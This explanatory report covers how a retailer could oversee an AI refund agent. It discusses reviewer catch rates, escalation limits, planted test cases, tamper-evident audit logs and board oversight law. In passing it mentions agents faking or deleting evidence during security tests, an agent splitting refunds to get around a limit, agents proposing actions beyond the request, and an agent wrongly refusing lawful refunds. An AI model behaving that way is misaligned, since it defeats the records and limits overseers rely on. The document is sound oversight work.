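The two errors would balance differently at a refund desk. If the study's rates applied to the retailer's 3,000 refunds, the fullest screen would stop about nine more bad refunds than the short description, but staff would refuse about 170 more sound ones. The rates probably wouldn't carry over exactly, because people who see a bad case in half their reviews are likely to be more suspicious than people who see one in a hundred. Still, a screen that helps staff catch more bad refunds may not be worth using if it also makes them refuse more sound ones.

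Asking people to approve fewer actions does not necessarily make them more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day, in sessions that averaged about 11 minutes. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on every action and approved 40% of the excessive ones. Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, which cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11. This group approved 67% of the excessive actions that still reached them.

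People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most rules left the decision to a later prompt. Total time, including setting the rules, was not reliably lower (129 seconds against 142). The 67% needs some care, because people saw prompts only for the kinds of action on which they had chosen "ask", and because the researcher decided which actions were "excessive". One of these was calling the airport to confirm a flight. Of the 34 people who decided on every action, 30 approved the call, and some of them may have wanted it.

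Reviewers' confidence is a poor substitute for a catch rate. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. Some of the agent's solutions contained a defect that the supplied checks missed. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

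In 65 of the 71 cases, the reviewers did at least one check beyond the compulsory one, but often it was a general check that could not have exposed the defect. In five cases they produced evidence of the defect and misread it. This limits what a company can learn from logging clicks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends recording how often people approve without opening the available evidence. A high rate is a useful warning sign, but the metric can't show whether people understood the evidence they opened.

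Review time has a similar weakness. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. But finding a defect leads to extra work, so the reviews may have taken longer partly because people caught the defect.

Better tools can also save time without improving decisions. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies with 12 people each. The third tested a new screen that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. People found errors faster with it (230 seconds, against 271 with the old screen), but their overall accuracy barely changed (77% against 73%). When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, up from 3.6. With only 12 people,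 the study was too small to rule out a moderate benefit or harm to accuracy.

The refund team should therefore use review time as a guide to what to investigate, not as a score. It should measure review time from when the reviewer opens the case to when they decide, and report time in the queue separately. A median of four minutes can hide a group of approvals made in three seconds, so the team should report the share of very fast decisions alongside the median.

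### Keeping escalation within a band

A lower escalation rate saves staff time but can let more bad refunds through. Suppose the retailer raises the threshold for a large refund so that staff see 1,000 refunds instead of 3,000, and 1% of them are still bad. Staff would then see only ten of the 30 bad refunds. Team A would still catch 90% of the bad refunds it sees, but it would stop nine instead of 27, and the other 20 would go out with no human decision.

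Too much escalation also weakens the control. If the desk has eight hours of review time a day, 3,000 refunds over 28 days leave about four and a half minutes for each. With 12,000 refunds, staff would have about 67 seconds for each. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues warn that sending people too many low-risk cases can lead teams to bypass the gate or approve cases mechanically. They recommend tracking queue delay, reviewer workload and the recurring reasons for escalation.

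This is why Tallam proposes a target band for the escalation rate instead of a minimum. For the retailer, the upper limit could come from staff capacity. If the desk can properly review 130 refunds a day, it can handle about 3,640 in 28 days, or 9% of proposals. The lower limit should depend on random checks of refunds that went out without review. If the share of bad refunds in those checks rises, the gate is probably escalating too few refunds or the wrong ones.

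The retailer needs to watch the number of cases as well as the percentage, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also advises. If proposals rise by half after a sale, an escalation rate of 7.5% is still within the band, but it sends the desk about 160 refunds a day, and the desk can only review 130 properly.

The escalation rate also depends on what counts as an escalation. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and people review about 50 of them. Counting flags would give a rate about 2,000 times as high as counting human reviews. These reviews check recorded activity and are not approvals, but a company that uses an AI system to screen its approval queue could face the same ambiguity.

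Some kinds of escalation can take more time than others. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, separated chats that software passed to a person from those in which workers stepped in on their own initiative. When the AI had reached the limits of its abilities, human help could compensate on average but took extra time. When workers stepped in early, chats lasted 9.5% longer than those that people handled from start to finish, a smaller increase than for the chats that software escalated. A single escalation rate would combine the two kinds. The refund team could also separate refunds escalated for their size from those escalated for missing evidence.

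### Measuring the catch rate with planted cases

The most direct way to find missed refunds is to review a sample again. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes a procedure that would suit this, in which a person and an AI model each judge a case without seeing the other's answer. If they disagree, a more experienced reviewer sees both answers and decides, and top reviewers audit a sample of the decisions. The retailer could put all 90 refusals through this process.

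Approvals are harder to check because so few are bad. A random sample of 300 from team B's 2,910 approvals would contain about three of its 26 missed refunds. For team A, the sample would most likely contain none. Either result would give only a rough estimate of the catch rate.

The retailer can also record errors that come to light later. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests logging whether people reviewed a piece of AI work and whether its defects surfaced during review, afterwards or in production. For refunds, this evidence would overrepresent wrongful refusals, because customers complain when staff wrongly refuse them but few will report that they received money they weren't owed.

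Because refund requests that staff should refuse are rare, the retailer can create some, mix them into the queue and count how many staff catch. If they catch 45 of 50, the estimated catch rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 96%. If they catch 9 of 10, the estimate is still 90%, but the interval widens to about 60% to 98%. Fifty cases split among five reviewers can therefore give a useful estimate for the team, but only a very rough one for each reviewer.

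The interval accounts only for chance, and the choice of cases can matter more. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, the share of hidden defects that people fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. A retailer that plants only obvious fraud will overestimate how well its reviewers catch bad refunds. It should base the cases on bad refunds it has found, include difficult ones, and report results by type. It should also plant unusual but valid refunds, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by refusing anything odd. Placing cases early and late in a shift would show whether attention declines as it did among Anthropic's testers.

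Adding 50 planted bad cases to 3,000 real refunds raises the share of bad cases from 1% to 2.6%, which may make staff more alert. One participant in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues began to suspect a trap after failing a task and checked more thoroughly in the next round. Overall, participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, although practice may explain part of the increase. The added care may not last. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so the drop is only suggestive.

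At four and a half minutes each, 50 planted cases take less than four hours of staff time, plus the time to write them. The greater danger is that a planted refund gets paid or delays a real customer. The retailer should use invented accounts and make sure that approving a planted case can't move money, as Anthropic did by changing only the text that testers saw. It should also exclude planted cases from the ordinary approval and escalation rates.

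Secret tests can damage trust between staff and managers. The retailer can tell staff that it plants test cases, but not which ones or when, and explain afterwards what they missed. When someone misses a case, the retailer should look first at workload and what the screen showed, since a reviewer with 67 seconds and no order history may have had little chance of catching the problem. Disciplining someone for one missed case would be unfair and would encourage staff to refuse valid refunds to protect themselves. In some countries the retailer may also have to consult employees before it starts testing.

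### Approvals that no longer fit the facts

A company can pay the wrong refund even when the reviewer decided correctly, because the facts may change before payment. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent at an insurer that may approve claims below $5,000 without senior review. It approves one for $4,800, but before payment a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The approval was valid when given but no longer covers the claim.

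One proposal is to store each approval with the facts, rules and authority it depended on. If any of these changes, the approval lapses and the system checks the case again just before the action runs. Restoring the old value does not revive the approval. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend that an approval apply only to the exact action the reviewer saw, with a new check if its details change.

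Bhadane and colleagues tested their design on 42 scripted cases, in which 15 approvals later became invalid. It stopped 14 of the affected actions before they ran and arranged compensation for the other, which had already taken effect. A comparison system that never rechecked approvals caught none of the 15. This is a weak comparison, because the researchers deliberately built the other system without rechecks, and a simple check of the rules at the moment of payment might have caught many of the same changes. They also wrote the cases, and two of the researchers may have a commercial interest in the design, judging by their email addresses.

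The rechecks raised the share of proposed actions sent to a person from 11.6% (5 of 43) to 32.6% (14 of 43). One of the 15 cases with nothing wrong also needed a second decision, because the amount had changed but was still within the same limit.

For the refund agent, the risk depends on the delay between approval and payment. If refunds go out within seconds, little can change. If the retailer pays them in a nightly batch, a warehouse worker might open a returned parcel and find it empty several hours after staff approved the refund. The retailer can track the time from approval to payment and the share of approvals that lapse before payment. It should not count a lapsed approval as a reviewer's mistake if the decision was right on the facts at the time. When a refund goes back for a second decision, the team should count one refund and two reviews. Otherwise the refund would appear twice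 in the escalation rate, and the retailer might conclude that the agent was proposing more large refunds when reviewers were only rechecking old ones.

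## Checking that the audit record is current and unaltered

Failure rates and approval rates are calculated from the log, so anyone who can change the log can change the metrics. An employee who approved a $900 refund for a friend could later edit the log to show $90. AI agents may tamper with records too. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) cites an investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face during internal security tests. About 700 agents took part, and the investigators documented attempts to fake, edit or delete evidence.

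### How a change becomes visible

A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common choice, always gives 32 bytes. The same data always produces the same fingerprint, and changing a single digit produces a completely different one.

The software must write every record in exactly the same format. If one program writes a refund as 90 and another writes it as 90.0, the fingerprints differ even though the amount is the same. Brömme therefore recommends fixed rules for timestamps, character encoding and field order.

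In a hash chain, the software calculates each record's fingerprint from that record and the previous record's fingerprint. The table shows four refunds, with invented fingerprints shortened to four characters.

| Record | Refund | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint if record 2 says $90 |
|---|---:|---|---|
| 1 | $40 | a41c | a41c |
| 2 | $900 | 7be9 | 5e02 |
| 3 | $25 | c630 | 93d1 |
| 4 | $70 | d27f | 1f8a |

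If the employee changes only the amount, a checker who recalculates the second fingerprint gets 5e02, while the log still contains 7be9. A more careful employee would also replace the last three fingerprints so that the chain looks correct. The retailer can still detect the change if it has already stored the original final fingerprint, d27f, somewhere the employee can't reach. This outside copy, called the audit anchor, would not match the new final fingerprint, 1f8a.

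A Merkle tree combines the fingerprints in pairs instead. The software hashes the fingerprints of records 1 and 2 together, does the same for records 3 and 4, and then hashes the two results to get a single fingerprint called the root. A change to any record changes the root. To prove that record 2 belongs to the tree, the retailer gives an auditor that record, the fingerprint of record 1 and the combined fingerprint of records 3 and 4. The auditor can then recalculate the root without seeing the other customers' refunds. For an hour's batch of 60 records, the proof needs only six fingerprints.

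Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combined both methods in a prototype of about 1,500 lines of Python. It chains the records, gathers them into batches and builds a Merkle tree for each batch. It then links each batch to the one before:

Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

Here H is the hash function, Mₜ is the root of the current batch's tree, ‖ joins two pieces of data, and Rₜ₋₁ is the result for the previous batch. The prototype stores Rₜ on a public blockchain, a shared record kept by many computers. If someone removes a whole batch, the result recalculated for the next batch won't match the stored one.

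The researchers tried four kinds of tampering, each at ten positions in an artificial log of 10,000 records.

| Tampering | Detected with chain only | Chain and Merkle tree | Chain, tree and anchor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Edit a record | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete a record | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap two records | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keep two versions of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain did not detect edits to the last record or its deletion, because no later fingerprint depended on it. The results without an anchor apply only to an attacker who doesn't recalculate the later fingerprints. A company could show one version of a log to its auditor and another to a business partner, and only the anchor exposed this, because each version can be internally consistent.

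Tallam also tested 2,000 random deletions. A chain alone revealed 88.2% of them, and regularly certifying its latest fingerprint raised this to 100%. The missed deletions were at the end of the log, which suggests that the test logs had only about eight or nine records each. A random deletion from a log of 40,000 records would almost never remove the last one, but someone hiding a recent refund could deliberately delete that record and everything after it.

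In the Flight Recorder test, 10,000 records divided evenly into batches of 100, so every record was in a finished batch. A live log always has newer records that no anchor covers yet, and the retailer needs to know how old the oldest of these is.

### Anchor freshness and job age

Anchor freshness measures this gap:

anchor freshness = current time − T

T is the latest moment up to which a verified anchor covers every record. A dashboard may instead show job age, the time since the anchoring job last reported success. Job age is easier to collect but can be badly misleading.

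Suppose it is 14:10. The anchoring job last reported success at 14:00, but no anchor covers records written after 09:00. Job age is 10 minutes, while anchor freshness is 5 hours 10 minutes. The refund agent makes about 60 proposals an hour, so someone could alter the records of about 300 proposals without causing a mismatch with any anchor.

Some log records can remain unanchored even when the anchoring job runs every hour. The job might keep reading an old copy of the log and anchor the same fingerprint each time, or one of two log servers might stop sending records at 09:00 while the other continues. In the second case, the newest anchored record might be from 13:59 even though the first server's records since 09:00 have no anchor. The team should therefore calculate freshness from the oldest unanchored record rather than the newest anchored record.

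Brömme counts an anchor only once others can verify that the outside service has included it and, where relevant, that the entry is final, so a successful request to the service is not enough. The retailer should have a separate program fetch the anchor, recalculate the fingerprint from the stored log and compare the two. If the anchoring job also ran this check, the same fault could affect both steps.

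If the agent proposes nothing for an hour overnight, every existing record may have an anchor, so freshness is zero. It would also be zero if logging had stopped. To tell the two apart, the retailer can write a small test record every five minutes and treat a missing one as a sign that logging has stopped.

### Choosing an interval and setting alarms

One precedent for a fixed schedule is CloudTrail, the activity log for Amazon's cloud, which issues a digest file every hour covering the past hour. According to AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure*, each digest contains the fingerprints of that hour's log files and the digital signature of the previous digest. The checking tool starts with the newest digest in the chosen period and works backwards. The digests are stored in the customer's account, so a checker should also confirm that none of the expected hourly files is missing.

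In Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website security certificates, a log that accepts a certificate issues a signed promise to add it to its Merkle tree within a set period, called the maximum merge delay. A company could make a similar commitment for its agent's records, for example that an anchor will cover every record within 90 minutes. Because the limit applies to each record, an anchoring job that runs on time but leaves records out would still breach it.

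A shorter interval exposes fewer records but requires more anchors. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computing work for 100 anchors on a test blockchain. They then projected the fees for Ethereum, a large public blockchain, and for a cheaper network built on top of it. Applied to the retailer, their assumptions give these costs for 28 days:

| Interval | Anchors | Proposals exposed just before an anchor | Cost on cheaper network | Cost on Ethereum |
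|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Daily | 28 | about 1,430 | $0.06 | $190 |
| Hourly | 672 | about 60 | $1.54 | $4,600 |
| Every five minutes | 8,064 | about 5 | $19 | $56,000 |

The fees and the price of Ethereum's currency ($2,500) are assumptions, and the costs exclude software and staff. On the cheaper network, fees are hardly a reason to anchor hourly instead of every five minutes. The extra work of handling failed or delayed anchors may matter more.

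Closing a batch after a fixed number of records can also leave a longer gap than expected. The paper assumes one event per second, so a batch of 100 fills in 100 seconds. The refund agent makes about one proposal a minute, so if each produced one record, a batch that size would take about 100 minutes to fill. The retailer should close a batch when it reaches a set size or a set age, whichever comes first.

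Anchoring need not delay refunds, because it can run in the background. In the prototype, recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds. The paper calls this the added delay, but plain logging took 20 microseconds, so the increase was about 28. Storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per event. Closing a batch and preparing its anchor took up to about 30 milliseconds, excluding network delay. These tests used artificial workloads, but a replay of 38 events from a real coding agent showed a smaller increase in recording time, about 14 microseconds.

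Brömme suggests anchoring high-impact events, such as human approvals and changes to access rights, immediately and anchoring routine messages in periodic batches. The retailer might want to give each change to the refund agent's refund limit its own anchor, because one altered limit could affect thousands of payments.

With hourly anchors, an alarm at 90 minutes would allow for some delay and still catch a missed anchor. In the example, it would have gone off at 10:30, well before the six-hour trigger for informing the risk officer, while an alarm based on job age would not have gone off.

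The retailer must also decide whether the agent keeps working when anchoring stops. The Flight Recorder lets actions continue, so exposed records accumulate until the connection returns. The retailer could let ordinary refunds continue and hold large ones. Bindschaedler and colleagues also warn that an operator may delay anchoring on purpose, perhaps to leave time for edits, so the alarm should run on a system that the log's operator can't switch off.

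### Other metrics to show beside freshness

The number of records awaiting an anchor shows how much is exposed. An hour's delay during a sale may affect several hundred refunds, while the same delay at night affects very few. The total value of those refunds would be useful too, since 50 large refunds may matter more than 300 small ones.

The team should report failed verifications together with the number of checks that ran. In the example, there might be no failures after 09:00 only because there were no anchors to check. The team should separately count checks that could not run, perhaps because the outside service was unavailable.

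Even one mismatch deserves investigation. It may have an innocent cause, such as a software update that changed the format of amounts in the log. The engineer can check whether the format changed in many records starting at the same time. A mismatch in a single old refund is more suspicious.

Mismatches also affect freshness. If someone alters a record from three weeks ago, T moves back to just before that record, and anchor freshness jumps to three weeks. Without a separate count of mismatches, the team might mistake tampering for a slow anchoring job. The team would miss the change if it checked only new records, so it should regularly recheck old ones. At speeds like the prototype's, rehashing a month's 40,000 refunds would take seconds. Brömme suggests also anchoring the results of these checks, which would prevent someone from quietly rewriting a failed check as a pass.

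Measuring the share of actions that produced any record requires a source outside the log, such as the payment system that showed 200 refunds missing from the retailer's log. Every anchor could be valid and fresh even with those refunds missing.

### What an anchor cannot show

An anchor shows that a record existed in a particular form by a particular time, but not that the record was true. Brömme points out that compromised logging software could discard the real message and anchor a harmless substitute, which would pass every later check. In the refund example, the employee could enter $90 in the log from the start, and the anchor would protect the false amount.

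An anchor also doesn't show that the log is complete. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their design's goals. If an agent acts through a route that bypasses the recorder, the action isn't recorded. Their linked batches reveal when a batch is missing, but not when someone kept a single record out of a batch before it closed.

Besides comparing the log with the payment system, the retailer can cover part of this gap by having reviewers sign each approval cryptographically, so that nobody else can enter an approval in their name. Bindschaedler and colleagues also propose running the recorder on hardware that can prove to an outsider which software it is running. This would make the recorder harder to bypass, but they leave it for future work.

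An anchor's timestamp shows only the latest time a record could have been written. A refund anchored at 14:00 could have happened at 13:59 or days earlier. If several agents send anchors at once, network delays can also change their order. Brömme therefore proposes a separate component that numbers events as they arrive.

A company must also keep the records themselves, because the anchor can prove that a lost log existed but can't restore its contents.

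Some benefits of an anchored log don't depend on the anchor. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted failures in artificial logs and searched for the relevant policy check. A text search returned 79 entries, of which one was relevant, while a search by field returned only that one. A company could get the same benefit from well-organized records without any cryptography.

### Where to store the anchor

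A public blockchain is only one possible place. Bindschaedler and colleagues compare it with simpler options:

| Option | Who or what a checker must trust | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Digest signed by the company or its supplier | Holder of the signing key | Negligible |
| Timestamping authority | The authority | Low |
| Transparency log | The log's operator | Low |
| Public blockchain | The network staying available | Medium |

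A timestamping authority receives a fingerprint of the log and returns a signed statement of when the fingerprint arrived. The company could get timestamps for two versions of its log and later show whichever suited it, so it should also send each timestamp to someone else, such as its auditor. A transparency log reduces this problem by publishing its entries so that outsiders can compare what they see.

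AWS signs CloudTrail's digests, but as Bindschaedler and colleagues note, anyone checking them has to trust AWS. That trust is reasonable if a retailer is worried about tampering by its own employees, but the digests would be a poor basis for settling a dispute with AWS.

For internal audits, the researchers think a hash chain in storage that nobody can overwrite is enough. They suggest that a timestamping authority or transparency log may be cheaper and simpler when two companies have already agreed on an auditor. In their view, a public blockchain is worthwhile when the parties to a dispute have no neutral intermediary they both accept.

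The paper describes the blockchain as the only option that needs no prior agreement on whom to trust. This advantage is limited, because a checker still has to learn which blockchain account belongs to the company and get the records and proofs from the company or someone else. The researchers did not build any of the simpler options for comparison, so their tests don't show that a blockchain works better.

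Brömme also proposes a design focused on blockchains, but presents no measurements and accepts the alternatives if their trust assumptions are clear. For the retailer, hourly timestamps with copies sent to its outside auditor would probably be enough. A company whose agents make deals with many unfamiliar companies has more reason to use a blockchain.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and support monitoring by the provider and the deployer (the organization using the system). For remote biometric identification, the log must also include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people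 who verified the result.

These duties do not apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. A European Union regulation that amended the act in July 2026 set these dates, which the law firm Cooley describes as extensions of the earlier deadlines. Systems on the market before the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

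Deployers must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. This rule appears in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended act. Financial institutions keep the logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires. Providers must give authorities access to the logs they control after a reasoned request.

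Neither the logging duty nor the six-month rule requires hash chains or anchors, and Bindschaedler and colleagues also read Article 12 this way. The refund agent is probably not high-risk, since ordinary retail refunds are not among the uses in Annex III. If a company does have to produce logs, anchors would help show that nobody edited them after the authority asked for them.

A company that deletes old records must plan for the effect on its chain. Tallam notes that it can keep the fingerprints and proofs for the deleted records, or accept a date before which nobody can check whether the log is complete. Customers may also have a right to have their personal data erased. The Flight Recorder can store the details of each event in encrypted form and put only fingerprints in the chain, so that destroying the key makes the details unreadable but leaves the chain checkable. Because anyone with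 the key for a batch can recreate the key for a single record, the company has to destroy the batch key or encrypt the batch again. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that this satisfies EU data protection law. Compliance may also depend on what the remaining data reveal about the customer.

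## What boards must oversee and what they are told

The retailer's staff can use failure rates, catch rates and anchor freshness to find faults in the refund agent and its controls. The directors make other decisions, such as whether to use the agent at all and how much money it may put at risk.

### Decisions that belong to the board

A board sets risk tolerance and holds senior executives to account. It also typically approves the company's strategy and largest spending, and it can stop or limit an activity. Managers prepare most of these decisions. In a survey of US banks by Bank Director (2026), more than half of respondents said that in strategic planning the board sets the appetite for risk, management develops the plan and the board approves it.

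PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* (2026) recommends that directors make managers state where the company wants to lead, where it will deliberately wait and where it will exit. Leaving an area can free money and management time for better uses. PwC also advises directors to watch running costs, because companies often pay for AI by use. If an AI refund agent handles twice as many requests, its bill may roughly double even though the board approved no new spending.

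The US National Association of Corporate Directors set up a commission in April partly because boards and managers often lack a shared understanding of where developing a strategy ends and carrying it out begins (NACD, 2026).

The table applies the board's decisions to the refund agent. In month one, 2% of its proposals failed the amount check.

| Decision | Question for the retailer's board | What the 2% leaves out |
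|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Should the agent also handle exchanges and repairs? | Whether customers and the company are better off with it |
| Risk tolerance | How much may the agent pay out wrongly before someone stops it? | The value of bad refunds that passed the gate |
| Major spending | Is the agent worth another year's cost? | Costs, savings and losses |
| Executives | Did the head of payments deal with problems in time? | Who knew about a problem, and when |
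| Stopping or limiting | Should staff take over all refunds? | Whether the retailer has enough staff to do it |

When a refund fails a check, it usually isn't paid. The failure rate doesn't include the sources of loss, which are bad refunds that passed the checks and payments that bypassed them.

The rate can also fall while the risk grows, for example if the agent gets around the limit by splitting large refunds into smaller credits. A director who saw only the rate would probably welcome the drop. If the rate fell because an engineer raised the limit, the director would want to know who authorised the change and how much more the agent could now pay out.

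A raw failure rate occasionally helps a board. Suppose directors have forbidden payments to suppliers under sanctions, and the agent's attempts to make such payments rise from none to 30 a month. The gate stops all 30, but the directors now know that only one check is preventing a serious breach of the law.

### The Delaware cases

Most large US public companies incorporate in Delaware, so its courts largely decide how much oversight American law requires of directors. Shareholders who believe directors neglected this duty can bring a derivative suit, in which they sue on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. According to *Duty of Oversight* (2026), the judge in the leading case called this claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" to win on.

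That case, Caremark (1996), concerned a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million after investigations into its payments to doctors who referred patients to it. The Court of Chancery, Delaware's court for company disputes, saw little evidence against the directors and approved a settlement that brought shareholders no money. The judgment is important for its general rule that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for reporting important information to them. Only a sustained or systematic failure of oversight makes them liable.

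Stone v. Ritter (2006) arose after AmSouth, a bank, paid $50 million in fines and penalties because its staff had failed to report suspicious transactions. The Delaware Supreme Court reaffirmed that directors are liable if they never set up any reporting system or controls, or if they set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it. AmSouth's directors won because the bank had a system that sent them reports, even though the system had failed to catch the problem. A March 2026 article on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog still treats these two grounds for liability as the foundation of the law.

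The court also treated such failures as disloyalty rather than carelessness. Delaware companies can excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith.

In Marchand v. Barnhill (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a suit go ahead against a board accused of having no system for overseeing food safety. Three people died in 2015 after eating ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries contaminated with listeria, a dangerous bacterium. According to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about the subject, and managers received worrying test results that never reached the directors. The company argued that it followed food safety rules and that managers discussed general operations with the board. The court decided that this was not enough for a company whose whole business depended on safe ice cream.

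Boeing faced a similar suit after two of its 737 MAX planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Shareholders alleged that when the planes crashed, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, the board did not regularly discuss it, and managers were not required to report safety problems to directors. The Court of Chancery let the main claims proceed in 2021, and the case ended that year in one of the largest settlements of its kind.

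Boeing's board created an aerospace safety committee in 2019, after the second crash, and the company expanded its reporting to directors. In January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew out of another Boeing plane at about 15,000 feet, and shareholders sued again. The court dismissed the new suit on 13 August 2026. *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (Larkin, Bookout and Bannon, 2026) reports that the complaint spent 95 pages reciting routine reports and presentations to the board. The shareholders offered these as evidence that directors had ignored warnings, but the court took them as evidence that the board was paying attention. It found that directors had received "copious reporting" (quoted in Mondaq's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference To Directors In Risk Management Cases*).

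The plug blew out because workers had removed its bolts during a repair and not put them back. They did not record the removal, so no report based on repair records could have warned the directors. Boeing's board met the legal standard with a reporting system that missed the fault. A board overseeing an AI agent would be in a similar position if it received long monthly reports based on a log that was missing 200 payments.

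### How high the bar remains

According to Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), the 2026 Boeing decision requires shareholders who allege that directors ignored a warning, or red flag, to show that the warning clearly signaled illegality or impending damage to the company, that the directors consciously ignored it, and that it closely related to the harm that followed. The court also distinguished business risks, on which directors may use their judgment, from clear legal duties, which they must obey.

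A 2% failure rate on the refund agent's amount check would not come close to this standard. The case would be much closer if directors learned from a memo that the agent had spent three months refusing refunds guaranteed by consumer law, especially if they did nothing about it.

Some oversight claims survive a motion to dismiss. *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case* (Bonadurer, 2026) reports that in September 2025 a Delaware court refused to dismiss such claims in a case about the drug maker Teligent. Surviving dismissal only means that the case can continue, and very few cases reach trial. An $8 billion claim against directors and officers of Meta reached trial in July 2025, but the parties settled on the second day.

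A trial over oversight at Blue Bell ended in March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) called a win for the directors highly probable, although their testimony had raised doubts in court about the company's system for reporting red flags.

Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) write in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* that no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim over AI by May 2026. In June, Akerman lawyers wrote in Law360's *Operational AI Washing* that there was still no final decision.

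The earlier cases suggest that a court would look at how central the AI system is to the business. A refund agent is probably not central to a general retailer's business. An online lender whose agent approves most of its loans is more like Blue Bell, because a serious fault could threaten the whole company and cause it to break lending law. That lender's directors would be taking a real legal risk if they had no regular way of hearing about the agent. They would probably be safe from liability if they received and discussed reports, even if the reports contained poor metrics. The law therefore gives boards a reason to set up regular reporting, but little guidance on what to measure.

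### Relying on officers' reports

Directors can't check the refund agent's log themselves, and Delaware law does not require them to. Section 141(e) of the state's General Corporation Law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records and on reports from its officers and employees. The protection also covers reliance on outside experts if the company chose the expert with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the matter is within the expert's competence.

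The protection has limits. In Smith v. Van Gorkom (1985), directors had approved the sale of their company, Trans Union, after a 20-minute oral presentation by its chief executive, without asking how he arrived at the price. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled that they could not rely on what he told them because they had made no reasonable inquiry into it.

The retailer's directors could normally rely on a risk officer's written statement that wrongful refunds were within the approved limit. That reliance would be harder to defend if the same report showed 200 payments missing from the log and nobody asked whether the loss estimate included them. Good-faith reliance protects directors only from liability, and the company still loses the money if the officer's estimate is wrong.

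### What financial supervisors expect

Supervisors of banks and insurers can demand more than the courts do, because they don't have to wait for a lawsuit or prove bad faith. In late 2025, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) examined AI use at selected large banks, insurers and trustees of superannuation (pension) funds. APRA (2026) described the results in an April letter to every firm it regulates.

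All the firms APRA examined were adopting AI, and many were trying or introducing it in work such as sorting insurance claims and processing loan applications. Their boards were keen on the benefits, especially productivity and customer experience, but many were still developing the technical knowledge they needed to challenge managers on AI risks. APRA found that boards relied too much on presentations and summaries from vendors and did not examine key risks closely enough, such as unpredictable model behaviour and the effect on critical operations.

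A vendor can usually show how its product performs in tests or across many customers, but it has an interest in selling that product. It may also know nothing about the retailer's refund limits, the workload of the retailer's review desk or the payments missing from its log.

APRA's letter sets two minimum expectations for boards. Directors should understand AI well enough to set direction and challenge management. They should also oversee an AI strategy that fits the firm's risk appetite and tolerances, with effective monitoring and reporting that covers the firm's dependence on outside suppliers. APRA wants this monitoring to have "clearly defined triggers" so the firm can act in time when an AI system does not work as expected.

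APRA explains why it thought this necessary in an attachment for executives. It found weak monitoring of AI systems after deployment, and few firms had continuous checks that would promptly reveal a drifting model or a control that had stopped working. Firms relied instead on occasional reviews and samples, which APRA considers poorly suited to AI systems that change over time. Many internal audit and risk teams lacked the skills and tools to assess AI, particularly AI agents. Some firms depended heavily on one supplier for several uses, and few had tested how they would replace it.

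If the audit team can't assess an agent and the vendor contract gives no right to audit it, directors can rely only on what the vendor and the managers who bought the product tell them.

APRA does not name any metrics or set numerical limits in the letter. It also doesn't say how many firms it examined or how many had each problem, so readers can't tell how common the problems are. The letter still matters to the firms it addresses because APRA says that its existing rules already cover AI, and that it will take stronger supervisory action, including enforcement where appropriate, against firms that fail to manage AI risks adequately.

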